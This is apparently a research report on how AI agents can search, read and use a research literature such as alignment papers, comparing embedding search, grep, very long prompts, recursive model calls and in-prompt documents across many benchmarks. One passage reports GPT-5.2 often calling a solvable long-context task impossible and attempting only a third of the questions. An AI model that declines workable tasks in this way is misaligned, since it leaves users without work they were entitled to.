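OpenScholar allows a cleaner comparison because Asai and colleagues tested the same model with and without their retrieval pipeline. Adding the pipeline to GPT-4o made its answers to literature questions 12% more correct. Scientists preferred GPT-4o's answers to ones written by experts 70% of the time with retrieval, but only 32% of the time without it. When asked for recent literature without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, according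 to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), but the models date from 2024, and the gap could be quite different for a current model.

Search can also connect papers that nobody has read side by side, which is hard to do when reading a literature in batches. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to look for evidence elsewhere that contradicted the claims in 93 biology papers. It flagged an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and human experts agreed with 70% of them.

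Coverage is much weaker. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven deep-research agents, which search and read over many steps, on finding the papers that experts cite on a topic. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21%. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, so more of what they listed was irrelevant.

Some of those misses may not matter. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that human authors systematically cite papers for reasons other than topic, for example to credit software. An agent could therefore do a good search and still score well below 100%, but that doesn't seem enough to explain a recall of 25%. A high score on finding one buried fact is weak evidence that an agent can find most of a field's relevant work.

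### Embedding search against plain text search

An agent with access to files can search them without an index. It can use grep, a simple program that lists every line containing a given string or pattern, and then open the files and read around the matches. One might expect this to work badly, since grep matches text rather than meaning and doesn't rank its results.

Earlier evidence favoured embeddings over word matching. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) has agents answer hard questions by combining clues from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Every language model it tested became more accurate when a strong embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, replaced BM25, and most of the commercial models also needed one to three fewer searches.

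But BM25 returned a ranked list, and an agent with grep can do more. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 830 of the benchmark's questions. It answered 69.0% correctly with the embedding search and 80.0% with grep and other file tools, at a 29% lower cost. They compared more kinds of search with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 of the questions:

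| Search tools | Correct answers | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% | 19 | $0.053 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45% | 18 | $0.050 |
| Grep and reading files | 61% | 19 | $0.036 |
| Full command line | 73% | 35 | $0.102 |

The file tools did better without finding more documents. With the full command line, the small model found only 28% of the documents that held the evidence, compared with 57% with embeddings. It made better use of the ones it found because it could search for an exact phrase, read the lines around it and use a name it saw there in the next search. Of the 176 questions that Sonnet got right only with file tools, the embedding search had found all the necessary documents for 59 and some of them for another 83.

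The size of the advantage is uncertain because the runs also differed in their harness, the software that manages the model's prompts and tools. Li and colleagues ran Sonnet's file searches in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the embedding searches in the benchmark's own pipeline. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the harness alone can change a score. It tested agents on 116 questions about long past conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 using grep scored 93.1% in one harness and 76.7% in another.

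In that study, grep beat embedding search by 2 to 23 points for every combination of model and harness when the results went straight into the prompt. When the tool wrote its results to a file for the agent to open, embedding search did better in five of ten combinations. Sen and colleagues' own harness began by showing the model 15 results from an embedding search, so even its grep runs had some help from embeddings. Questions about a conversation also probably repeat its wording more than research questions repeat a paper's. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search by text alone. The agent had the best result on five of eight question sets, but the paper found embeddings better suited to cases where the wording varies.

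Text search with grep gets worse as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated ones, accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 it was 37.5%, and some runs hit the limit on tool calls. The small size of the alignment literature is an advantage here, because even the broadest count, about 45,000 articles, is less than half the size at which grep did well.

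The low coverage is a worry for research, though. One good document is often enough to answer a benchmark question, but an agent checking whether anyone has already tried its idea needs a search that misses very little. On this evidence, an agent should have both tools. Embeddings would let it first search broadly across documents that use different vocabularies, and grep would let it check details and follow up names and terms.

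### Knowing what to ask

Even with a good search tool, the model has to write the query. Some people therefore argue that retrieval can't replace parametric knowledge, because a model that has never encountered an idea lacks both the name to search for and any sign that it needs to search. The keyword tool in *A-RAG* (2026), for example, matches terms literally, and its instructions call for specific terms of one to three words, which are hard to choose without knowing the field.

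Some results suggest that agentic search lets a model pick up the vocabulary as it goes. PaperQA2 was significantly less accurate when Skarlinski and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps. They attributed the drop to losing the agent's ability to change its keywords after seeing the search results. Zhao and colleagues compared search tools on difficult questions from biology, economics, robotics and other fields. BM25 was among the worst with a single query, but when an agent based on GPT-5-mini could refine its queries and decide when to stop, its answers scored 4.42 out of 5 with BM25 and 4.43 with the strongest embedding model. The agent needed slightly more rounds with BM25, 5.7 instead of 5.1.

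This answer is weaker than it seems. The agent closed the gap by proposing specific keywords, and in biology or economics it had plenty of stored knowledge to draw on. Testing the argument would require a model that is strong in general but has little knowledge of the field it is searching, and these experiments didn't include one. The gain on *BRIGHT* from having a language model reason about the query has the same explanation, because the model adds words from its stored knowledge.

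The failures that Zhao and colleagues describe look much more like a newcomer's. In one run, the agent searched thirteen times for information about a robotics plugin, found neither relevant document, and wrongly concluded that the plugin was obsolete. In another, twelve rounds of rephrased queries returned 60 results but only 28 different documents. In a third, the agent devoted seven rounds to one half of a two-part question about climate data. Searching again helps when the first results contain a clue. Otherwise, the agent tends to repeat similar searches and then answer anyway.

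Following citations can find relevant papers without relying on shared vocabulary. PaperQA2 can look up the papers that cite a useful paper and those it cites, and removing this ability significantly lowered its recall. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* reports a much bigger effect. An agent that started from the full text of a finished paper and repeatedly expanded its bibliography had about ten times the recall of plain keyword search. But the finished paper already contained the right terms and a list of references. Citation databases also cover forum posts poorly, so following citations is least effective when an academic paper and a forum post describe the same idea in different words.

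*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of the situation an AI researcher would face. It gives an agent a brief of the research problem behind each of 476 computer-science papers, without the solution. The agent searches literature published at least three months before the paper for work that would help solve the problem, and gets credit for finding work that the paper cited. The best agent scored 0.284 on nDCG@10. If at least ten equally useful papers exist, a list of ten gets that score when only its first and last entries are useful.

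The score understates the agents' ability somewhat, because they get no credit for finding a useful paper that the authors didn't cite. Even so, language models know computer science well, so knowing the vocabulary is not enough. The agent also has to work out what kind of earlier result would help, which is close to the research judgement that Africa considers the main bottleneck in alignment. Agents can learn some of this. Ding and colleagues used hindsight to build examples of good searches, and agents given these examples searched better on new problems.

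Because the literature is small, an agent could also start with a prompt full of summaries from the 2026 database instead of a query, and pick up the field's terms before it searches for anything. This would help most with ideas the agent didn't know existed, if it can make good use of such a long prompt.

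## How well models use a very long prompt

The best models of late 2026 can find one passage in a prompt of nearly a million tokens almost without error. Models have done much worse on tests where the answer depends on many parts of the text, even though those prompts were often at most an eighth as long. Many questions about a research field are like this, so even if sixty papers fit in the prompt, a model may describe poorly how they relate.

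### Attention and caching in a full prompt

The model has to process the entire input before it writes its first word, which can take over two minutes for the longest prompts, according to AI Central's *The million token models*. For each token it computes a key, which later positions use to judge the token's relevance, and a value, which carries the token's information. Attention at a later position gives every earlier token *j* a relevance score s(j) and turns the scores into weights:

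weight(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(i))

The sum runs over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1, and more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 points above all the others, which have equal scores. Among 10,000 other tokens it gets 69% of the weight, but among a million it gets only 2%. To keep half the weight among a million, it would need a lead of 13.8 points. Real models have many attention heads in many layers, and developers train them on long inputs, so they don't degrade this simply. Still, the arithmetic shows why a longer prompt requires a sharper distinction between relevant and irrelevant text, and why passages that resemble the right one do more harm than unrelated ones, since their scores are nearly as high.

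Keys and values depend only on the tokens that come before them, so prompt caching can store them for reuse, but only if the papers come first, in the same order, and the question comes last. Caching saves money and most of the waiting time. It doesn't make the answers more accurate, because attention from each new question still spreads over every stored token. This order also means the model processes the papers before it sees the question. That may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic advises putting long documents first. Putting the question at the end improved answers by up to 30% in its tests, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

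The advertised context window is only the longest input that a provider's system will process. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as reproducing a list of repeated words. Chroma sells a retrieval database and benefits from this conclusion, but academic tests also find that accuracy falls with length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length itself reduces performance, even when a model has found the right text.

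### Finding one passage among many

The oldest test hides a sentence containing a fact (the "needle") in unrelated text (the "haystack") and asks the model for the fact. In December 2023, Claude 2.1 passed Anthropic's version only 27% of the time. Its score rose to 98% when Anthropic made it begin its answer with the most relevant sentence. Frontier models now solve such tests reliably at more than a million tokens (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, *Recursive Language Models*, 2025). But the needle is easy to spot because it has nothing to do with the text around it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticised the tests for this and instead used pairs of claims written by people who had read whole books.

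MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can find one passage among others like it. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for poems, essays and other short pieces, and several of the requests are identical. The model has to reproduce a particular piece, such as the third poem about otters. The hardest standard version has eight identical requests, and the pieces written for them come from the same source as the rest of the conversation. This is a little like having eight papers with similar experiments in the prompt and needing the numbers from one of them.

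Results near a million tokens varied widely in early 2026. Anthropic reported 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* repeats Anthropic's figures for rival models. CodingFleet's *Context Window Lie* and AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* list scores for later models, and Willison gives scores for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Eight needles, near one million tokens | Reported by |
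|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | AnotherWrapper |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | AnotherWrapper |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Willison |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1% | AnotherWrapper |

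Small differences in this table mean little because the models were not all tested the same way. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own models with the maximum amount of reasoning and took the scores for Gemini and GPT models from a third party. Prompt lengths also differ, and the scores for Astra, Muse Spark and the GPT-5.6 models cover anything from 512,000 to a million tokens. These inconsistencies are less likely to explain the large differences. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the model it replaced, so a newer model is not always better at using a long prompt. Prompt length also matters, as Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at the shorter length of 256,000 tokens.

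Astra and Muse Spark have nearly solved MRCR, but this test only requires a model to find the right copy and repeat it, so they may still do poorly at other tasks involving long text. In Graphwalks, the prompt lists the connections in a large network and the model has to trace paths through it. GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% on the main version of Graphwalks at a million tokens, far below its 74.0% on MRCR.

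### Questions that share no words with the answer

Needle tests usually repeat words from the question in the needle, so attention can find the needle by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. In one needle, a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The wording doesn't connect the needle to the question, so the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

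Most of the models tested scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. GPT-4.1, which accepts a million tokens, scored 64.7% at 128,000. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also lost more than half of their accuracy by 32,000 tokens on the hardest questions. Accuracy fell further when the text included a sentence that repeated the question's keyword without answering the question.

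These models are old as of late 2026, and newer frontier models probably do better, but small models still show the same weakness. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, its accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. That makes it risky to use a small model to read a literature with inconsistent vocabulary.

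NoLiMa may underestimate how hard this task is with alignment papers. Dresden's opera house is well known, so a model almost certainly learned the missing link in pretraining. It may have seen the link between "strategic failure" and sandbagging far less often. The irrelevant passages in a real literature are also more confusing. *UNREAL* (2026) added irrelevant passages to NoLiMa and found that those a search tool had picked as relevant lowered scores more than random ones did. The gap widened with more passages. A prompt with sixty papers on the same topic consists mostly of passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

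### Combining information from the whole text

A researcher who wants to know how often a monitoring method has failed, and whether it fails more with larger models, must combine information from multiple passages. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) has two tests of this kind. The first uses long lists of short texts, such as messages that may or may not be spam, each with a date and a user. The model must categorize each text and then answer a question about the totals, such as whether spam became more common after a certain date, so almost every line matters. The second uses transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, from 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens long, and asks about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand. A numerical answer that is off by *e* scores 0.75^e points, so an answer that is off by two still scores 0.56.

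Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. On single game transcripts of around 55,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored about 59% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51%. When Bertsch and colleagues labelled every short text with its correct category, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant items and adding them up rather than in categorising them.

Some models lost most of their points by not answering. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning in 45% of cases and never answered. GPT-5.2 often called the task impossible. It attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got about 37% of all questions right. GPT-5.2 does very well on MRCR, so a high MRCR score does not establish that a model can survey a field.

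*SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) fills the prompt with full scientific papers, so its material looks more like a research field than that of any other test here. The papers are longer than the 15,000 tokens assumed earlier, so a million tokens hold only about 46 of them. The questions are about authors, titles and references, such as how many of the papers are cited by others in the collection but cite none themselves. At 128,000 tokens, or fewer than six papers on average, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 46.5% of the questions exactly right. GPT-4.1, which answered without reasoning first, got 11.7% at that length and 2.5% at a million tokens.

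o4-mini's accuracy rose to 87.8% when it was given the same facts in a table of about 2,000 tokens, so it could do the counting and sorting but had trouble collecting the facts from the papers. Models were especially weak on questions about citations and questions containing "not". Several reasoning models made a sensible plan and then invented the numbers it required.

Li, Gurung and colleagues argue that a model that fails at such easily identified details is unlikely to succeed at deeper analysis. That is plausible but not certain, because many good researchers would also do badly at counting references from memory, and a short program does it better than either a researcher or a model. Comparing claims is difficult for a different reason. Two papers may both report that a model "deceived" its overseers, while one uses the word for a false statement and the other for a hidden plan. SciTrek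 doesn't test whether a model notices such differences.

Tests with newer models point the same way, though the tasks are less like research. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked them to find a run of consecutive words that met some condition. The models found it harder to check whether neighbouring words were in alphabetical order than to check each word separately. Accuracy fell sharply when near-misses were scattered through the list. Each list contained exactly one matching run, but most models did worse when asked for all matching runs instead of any one. Opus did better. The 16,000-token cap on output may explain part of the failure, since checking a long list in writing takes many tokens.

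Finding contradictions in a literature means comparing papers in pairs, and sixty papers make 1,770 pairs. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab adapted the Oolong benchmark to ask for every pair of entries that meets some condition. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on this version with only 32,000 tokens of text.

Research also depends on noticing what nobody has tested. Willison describes *AbsenceBench*, a 2025 experiment in which models saw a text and a copy with parts removed and had to say what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average at 71.2%, but no model in his summary got more than 40% on code changes. *AbsenceBench* suggests that models struggle because attention can focus on words that are present but has nothing to focus on where words are missing. A gap in a literature should be even harder to notice, because there is no complete copy to compare it with.

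### Reading everything or retrieving a part

Whether a long prompt beats retrieval depends on how much of the text the answer needs. Bertsch and colleagues compared the two on the game transcripts. GPT-5 with a search tool could run code and take up to five steps, but it scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 with one whole transcript in its prompt and 18 points lower with two. The answers draw on dozens of small events, so a search that returns only half of them gives a wrong total. The tool used BM25, a basic search method, over single lines of dialogue, so a better tool might narrow the gap.

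Other questions need only a few passages, and the rest of the text can make a model's answers worse. On LOFT, a set of long-context tasks, *UNREAL* found that a model did better with selected passages than with the full text, no matter how many passages were selected. The paper tested Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model, and irrelevant text may affect a frontier model less. In the earlier test with 46 short descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it read everything, but the full text was very short.

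The best way for a model to use the same sixty papers therefore depends on the alignment researcher's question. If the question is whether anyone has used a certain kind of probe to detect sandbagging, it is better to search the papers and then read the best five in full. But the model has to go through every paper that reports results for such probes to find how their success varies with model size, because leaving some out could change the answer. When Anthropic announced the million-token window, it said that developers no longer need "lossy summarization" to work with long texts. That may be fair for looking up details, but it is too strong for questions that draw on everything in the window.

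### Dividing the reading among several calls

An agent can also work with the whole collection without putting it into one prompt. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab call their version of this a recursive language model. A program stores the documents as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model only their length, their opening text and instructions for accessing them. The main model then writes code, which might print the first page of a few papers to show how they are laid out, split the collection into single papers, and run a loop that sends each one to another model with a question. The session stores the answers as new variables, and the main model receives only a short extract of whatever its code prints. It then writes more code and repeats the process until it marks one variable as the final answer.

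For a question about monitoring failures in 4,000 papers, each call in the loop could extract the method, model size and result from one paper. This should be easier than collecting facts from a prompt full of papers, as SciTrek requires. Ordinary code could then sort and count the replies, so no model would have to add up long lists as in Oolong. The main model could also compare papers directly, in pairs. All 4,000 papers would make about 8 million pairs, which is far too many, but if the first loop leaves 100 relevant papers, there are only 4,950 pairs. Comparing pairs is better than reading in fixed batches, where two papers that contradict each other usually end up in different prompts.

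The table shows scores out of 100, with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the loop. "Summarising as it reads" means that an agent condenses the text whenever its context window fills up. OpenCode is a coding agent, which here had the documents in a file.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | Oolong (131,000) | Oolong in pairs (32,000) |
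|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with BM25 search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Summarising as it reads | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, without calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

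The score of zero on BrowseComp-Plus only means that the documents didn't fit in the context window. On that benchmark and on the code questions, an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the one-level recursive model, so most of the gain there came from keeping the documents outside the prompt. Calls to other models produced the gain on Oolong, where a model has to read every line, and mattered most on the pairs task. Oolong had 50 questions and the pairs task had 20, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

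With one level of calls, the recursive model answered a question over 1,000 documents for $0.99 on average, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would need $1.50 to $2.75 just to read them all once. On Oolong, the recursive model cost about three times as much as reading the text directly. A few runs were very expensive because the model kept trying without finding an answer. The method needs a model that writes reliable code. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, made many syntax errors, and extra levels of calls often lowered its scores.

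A recursive model can cost less than reading the full text only because it skips some of it. Zhang and colleagues observed that on BrowseComp-Plus, the model often used its prior knowledge to choose which documents to pass on for reading. If the main model filters 4,000 papers for the word "sandbagging", it will drop the post on "strategic failure" before any model has read it. To avoid that, it would have to send every paper to another model call, which would bring the cost closer to that of reading the whole collection.

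Each call also returns only the answer to the question in its instructions. A call that is asked for a success rate will report 92% and may not mention that the paper tested only one model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a strict form of this design, in which the calling model receives the answer to a sub-problem and none of the work behind it. An agent that summarises as it reads loses more, because it no longer has the original text. The summarising agent's low score on pairs in the table probably exaggerates this loss, since Zhang and colleagues saved money by using GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to write the summaries. In a recursive model the original papers remain in the session, so the main model can go back and ask about the caveat if something in the replies gives it a reason to.

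The evidence comes mostly from texts that divide neatly into separate items. Each line in Oolong's lists makes sense alone. The recursive model was not tested on the game transcripts, where an event may depend on something said an hour earlier. Research writing falls somewhere in between. A paper usually makes sense without the others, but a forum post may reply to an argument three posts back, and a reader who sees only the reply could easily mistake which side its author is on.

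## Supplying missing facts at inference time

A model that lacks a fact can usually use it if the prompt includes a passage stating it. This is the best-supported part of the case for supplying the alignment literature at inference time. In one experiment, adding a single relevant paragraph to the prompt removed models' disadvantage on rare facts. In two others, models could use facts from the prompt that researchers had deliberately kept out of training. The main risk is that a passage without the answer can stop a model from giving a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

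### Rare facts with and without a document

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared what models know with how often their pretraining text covers it. To measure coverage of a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with a program that recognises names and links them to encyclopedia entries, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough. When they read 300 of the matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information.

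Closed-book accuracy, measured without any document in the prompt, rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The questions with few relevant documents weren't simply harder, since people who could see the background text for a similar set of questions did best on those with the fewest relevant documents.

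To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every relevant document, about 30% of the dataset. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what remained. Compared with a model trained on the full dataset, it did much worse on questions that had lost many documents but about the same on questions that had lost only a few, because the full-dataset model rarely answered those correctly either. For a model of that size, a handful of documents was little better than none. An alignment result that appears in one paper and two forum posts is covered by about that many documents.

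Kandpal and colleagues gave models from the GPT-Neo family, with up to 20 billion parameters, a 300-word Wikipedia extract that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. The researchers think questions about rare facts tend to be simpler once the text is available.

In a more realistic test, the word-matching method BM25 retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs. The models still beat their closed-book scores at every level of rarity and no longer did badly on rare facts. BM25 was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts, so some of the disadvantage now came from the search tool instead of the model.

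Using a different model or a larger one looks less promising. Kandpal and colleagues compared five pretraining datasets and found that they ranked questions in nearly the same order by number of relevant documents, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Models from different developers therefore probably have gaps in the same places, so an agent can't count on a second model to know what the first one missed. If BLOOM's trend held, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match a strong question-answering system on rare facts. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate is better evidence that adding parameters helped slowly than of how large a current model would need to be.

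### When the retrieved paragraph is the wrong one

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that larger models did little better on obscure subjects. They wrote 14,000 questions about subjects such as books, films and people, and measured how well known each subject was by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 most obscure subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters answered about 15% of questions correctly and the far larger GPT-3 answered 19%. Nearly all the benefit of size came from well-known subjects. With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in its prompt, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on the questions about obscure subjects.

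However, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval on well-known subjects. The table shows its accuracy with a retrieved paragraph in the prompt, calculated from percentages published by Mallen and colleagues.

| | Paragraph contained the answer | Paragraph did not contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 knew the answer without retrieval | 93% | 32% |
| GPT-3 did not know the answer without retrieval | 74% | 4% |

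When given the right paragraph, GPT-3 correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions it had got wrong from memory, but its accuracy was still 19 points lower than on questions it could already answer. This gap may overstate the value of stored knowledge, because the questions GPT-3 didn't know may have been harder, and some paragraphs may have mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question.

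The search tool found a paragraph containing the answer only 42% of the time. When it didn't, GPT-3 missed about two-thirds of the questions it had answered correctly on its own. As a result, retrieval raised overall accuracy only from 34% to 41%.

GPT-3 is very old by late 2026. It was also given only one paragraph and couldn't search again, whereas a current agent can reject a useless result and try another query. But the problem probably hasn't disappeared, since irrelevant passages also made models abandon correct answers in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier.

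Mallen and colleagues reduced the damage from retrieval by using it only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. This gave GPT-3 its best score, 46.5%, which was 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Alignment research involves both obscure and well-known subjects. An agent may need an obscure result about monitoring, which calls for a search of the alignment literature, and then the standard way to set a learning rate. The model can probably answer the learning-rate question from memory, and a search of a few thousand alignment papers is likely to return something irrelevant.

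### Why rare facts are hard to store

A model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training text. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. A standard model with 1.4 billion parameters got only 17% right for the elements mentioned least in its training data. The researchers attribute this to forgetting. Every document adjusts the same weights, so text on other subjects keeps overwriting what the model learned from a few rare documents.

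They tried to prevent this by adding a bank of extra parameters. A program first sorts the training documents into clusters of similar text and assigns a block of parameters to each cluster. Training changes a block only when a document belongs to its cluster, and when someone asks a question, the model loads only the blocks for similar text. With extra parameters equal to about 10% of the model's size, accuracy on the rarest elements rose to 83%. The test covered only about 24 elements, and gains across a range of knowledge tests were much smaller, for example from 40.9% to 45.9% for a model with 410 million parameters. Still, the result suggests that the problem depends partly on how models store knowledge, not just on the amount of alignment text. A developer could in principle give alignment its own block, but a researcher with access only to a finished commercial model could not.

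How a text states a rare fact also affects whether a model can recall it. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented villagers, each of the form "this villager, who does such and such, is the parent of this child". The description in the middle had nothing to do with the child. When the test sentences left it out, the models gave the right names a much lower probability than a perfect learner would. This happened with GPT-2 XL, Mistral 7B and, in a version written as conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

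Letting a language model look up sentences from its own training data improved its predictions. The lookup compared the model's current internal state with its states during those sentences, then raised the probability of the words that had followed the closest matches. Since the model had already seen this text, the gain came from better access to it. Models could have similar trouble recalling alignment research. If a negative result appears in only one forum post, a model trained on that post always sees the result with the same model name, author and dataset, and might recall it only when a question repeats those details. With more descriptions of the result, it could learn which details don't matter.

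A fact may be stored in a model's weights but still be missing from its answer. Badhe and colleagues point out that many systems choose each token only from the most probable candidates, which can exclude the correct token for a rare fact. Training also rewards a typical answer when the exact one is uncertain. In their example, a model might describe a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant because most people there were. A model asked about an obscure alignment result could similarly describe what usually happens in machine learning, and readers could not tell from the answer that it was a guess. A document in the prompt can help in both cases by making the right tokens more probable.

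### How many facts weights can hold

There is also a mathematical argument for lookup. Suppose a model has *P* parameters of *b* bits each and has to recall *N* unrelated facts, each with *V* equally likely answers. Its weights can be in at most 2^(bP) different states, while there are V^N possible sets of answers. To be able to store any of those sets, the model needs at least as many states as there are sets, so

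N ≤ bP / log₂ V

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise in its weights, and that a model that uses a tool can recall an unlimited number of facts with a simple circuit. Roughly, the model only needs to form a query and copy the result, and neither task grows with the number of stored facts. A later version of the paper, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, reports controlled experiments in which models that used tools consistently beat models that memorised.

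*T1* (2025) proves a related result for small models that check sums. Without a tool, the model's weights must hold an amount of information about the training examples that grows at least with the cube of the size of the number range. A tool that checks the sum reduces that amount to zero.

The counting argument depends on the facts being unrelated. If some facts follow from others, a model can store a rule and work out the rest, so it may be able to give more facts than the bound allows. Lookup works only if the store contains the fact, the entry is correct, and the query selects it. Searches of a research literature often fail to select the right entry.

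For a literature as small as alignment, the bound is also far below a real model's size. Suppose each of the 4,000 papers in the 2026 database contains 100 separate facts, each with 1,000 possible answers. A fact then takes about 10 bits, so all 400,000 facts take 4 million bits, which 250,000 parameters of 16 bits could hold in principle. If real training stored facts a hundred times less efficiently, they would still need only 25 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model.

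The facts compete for space with everything else in pretraining, but lack of room is unlikely to be the main reason a large model doesn't know them. More likely, they appeared too rarely in the training data or were overwritten as training continued. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to store the whole web in a model's weights, but it does little to favor lookup over further training for a few thousand papers.

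### Withholding facts from training and supplying them later

Comparing rare facts with common ones leaves some doubt about whether a document can replace pretraining exposure, because even a rare fact may have appeared a few times. A cleaner test is to remove a subject from the training data, then evaluate the model with and without documents about it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to filter one sensitive scientific subject out of pretraining data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents that seemed related to the subject. They erred on the side of removing too much, and dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents. In one closed-book test, where a model judged each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated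 subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed subject, and told it to make the questions hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When each prompt included the right abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. The filtered models could still use a fact stated in the prompt, even though they had seen far less about this subject than current models have probably seen about alignment.

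Further training gave the filtered models the missing knowledge much more slowly than the prompt did. They remained substantially resistant to learning it through up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The comparison is biased towards the prompt, because each abstract only needed to contain the answer to one question, while the training needed to cover the whole subject.

The open-book test was also about as easy as such a test can be. The prompt always included an abstract containing the answer, and the question was meant to be trivial for anyone who had read that abstract. The models still had general knowledge of neighbouring subjects. An AI system that knows machine learning well but little about alignment would have a similar advantage, though its task would rarely be so simple.

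Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed facts across all subjects rather than just one. Before training, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with tags such as PERSON184. A name's tag stayed the same within a document but could change between documents, so the model could follow a story about a person without learning anything about that person in general. The program missed 10% to 13% of the names and deliberately kept numbers and dates. For each "knowledgeless" model, Cohen and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same design and amount of data. They replaced names in the test questions and restored the real names in the answers.

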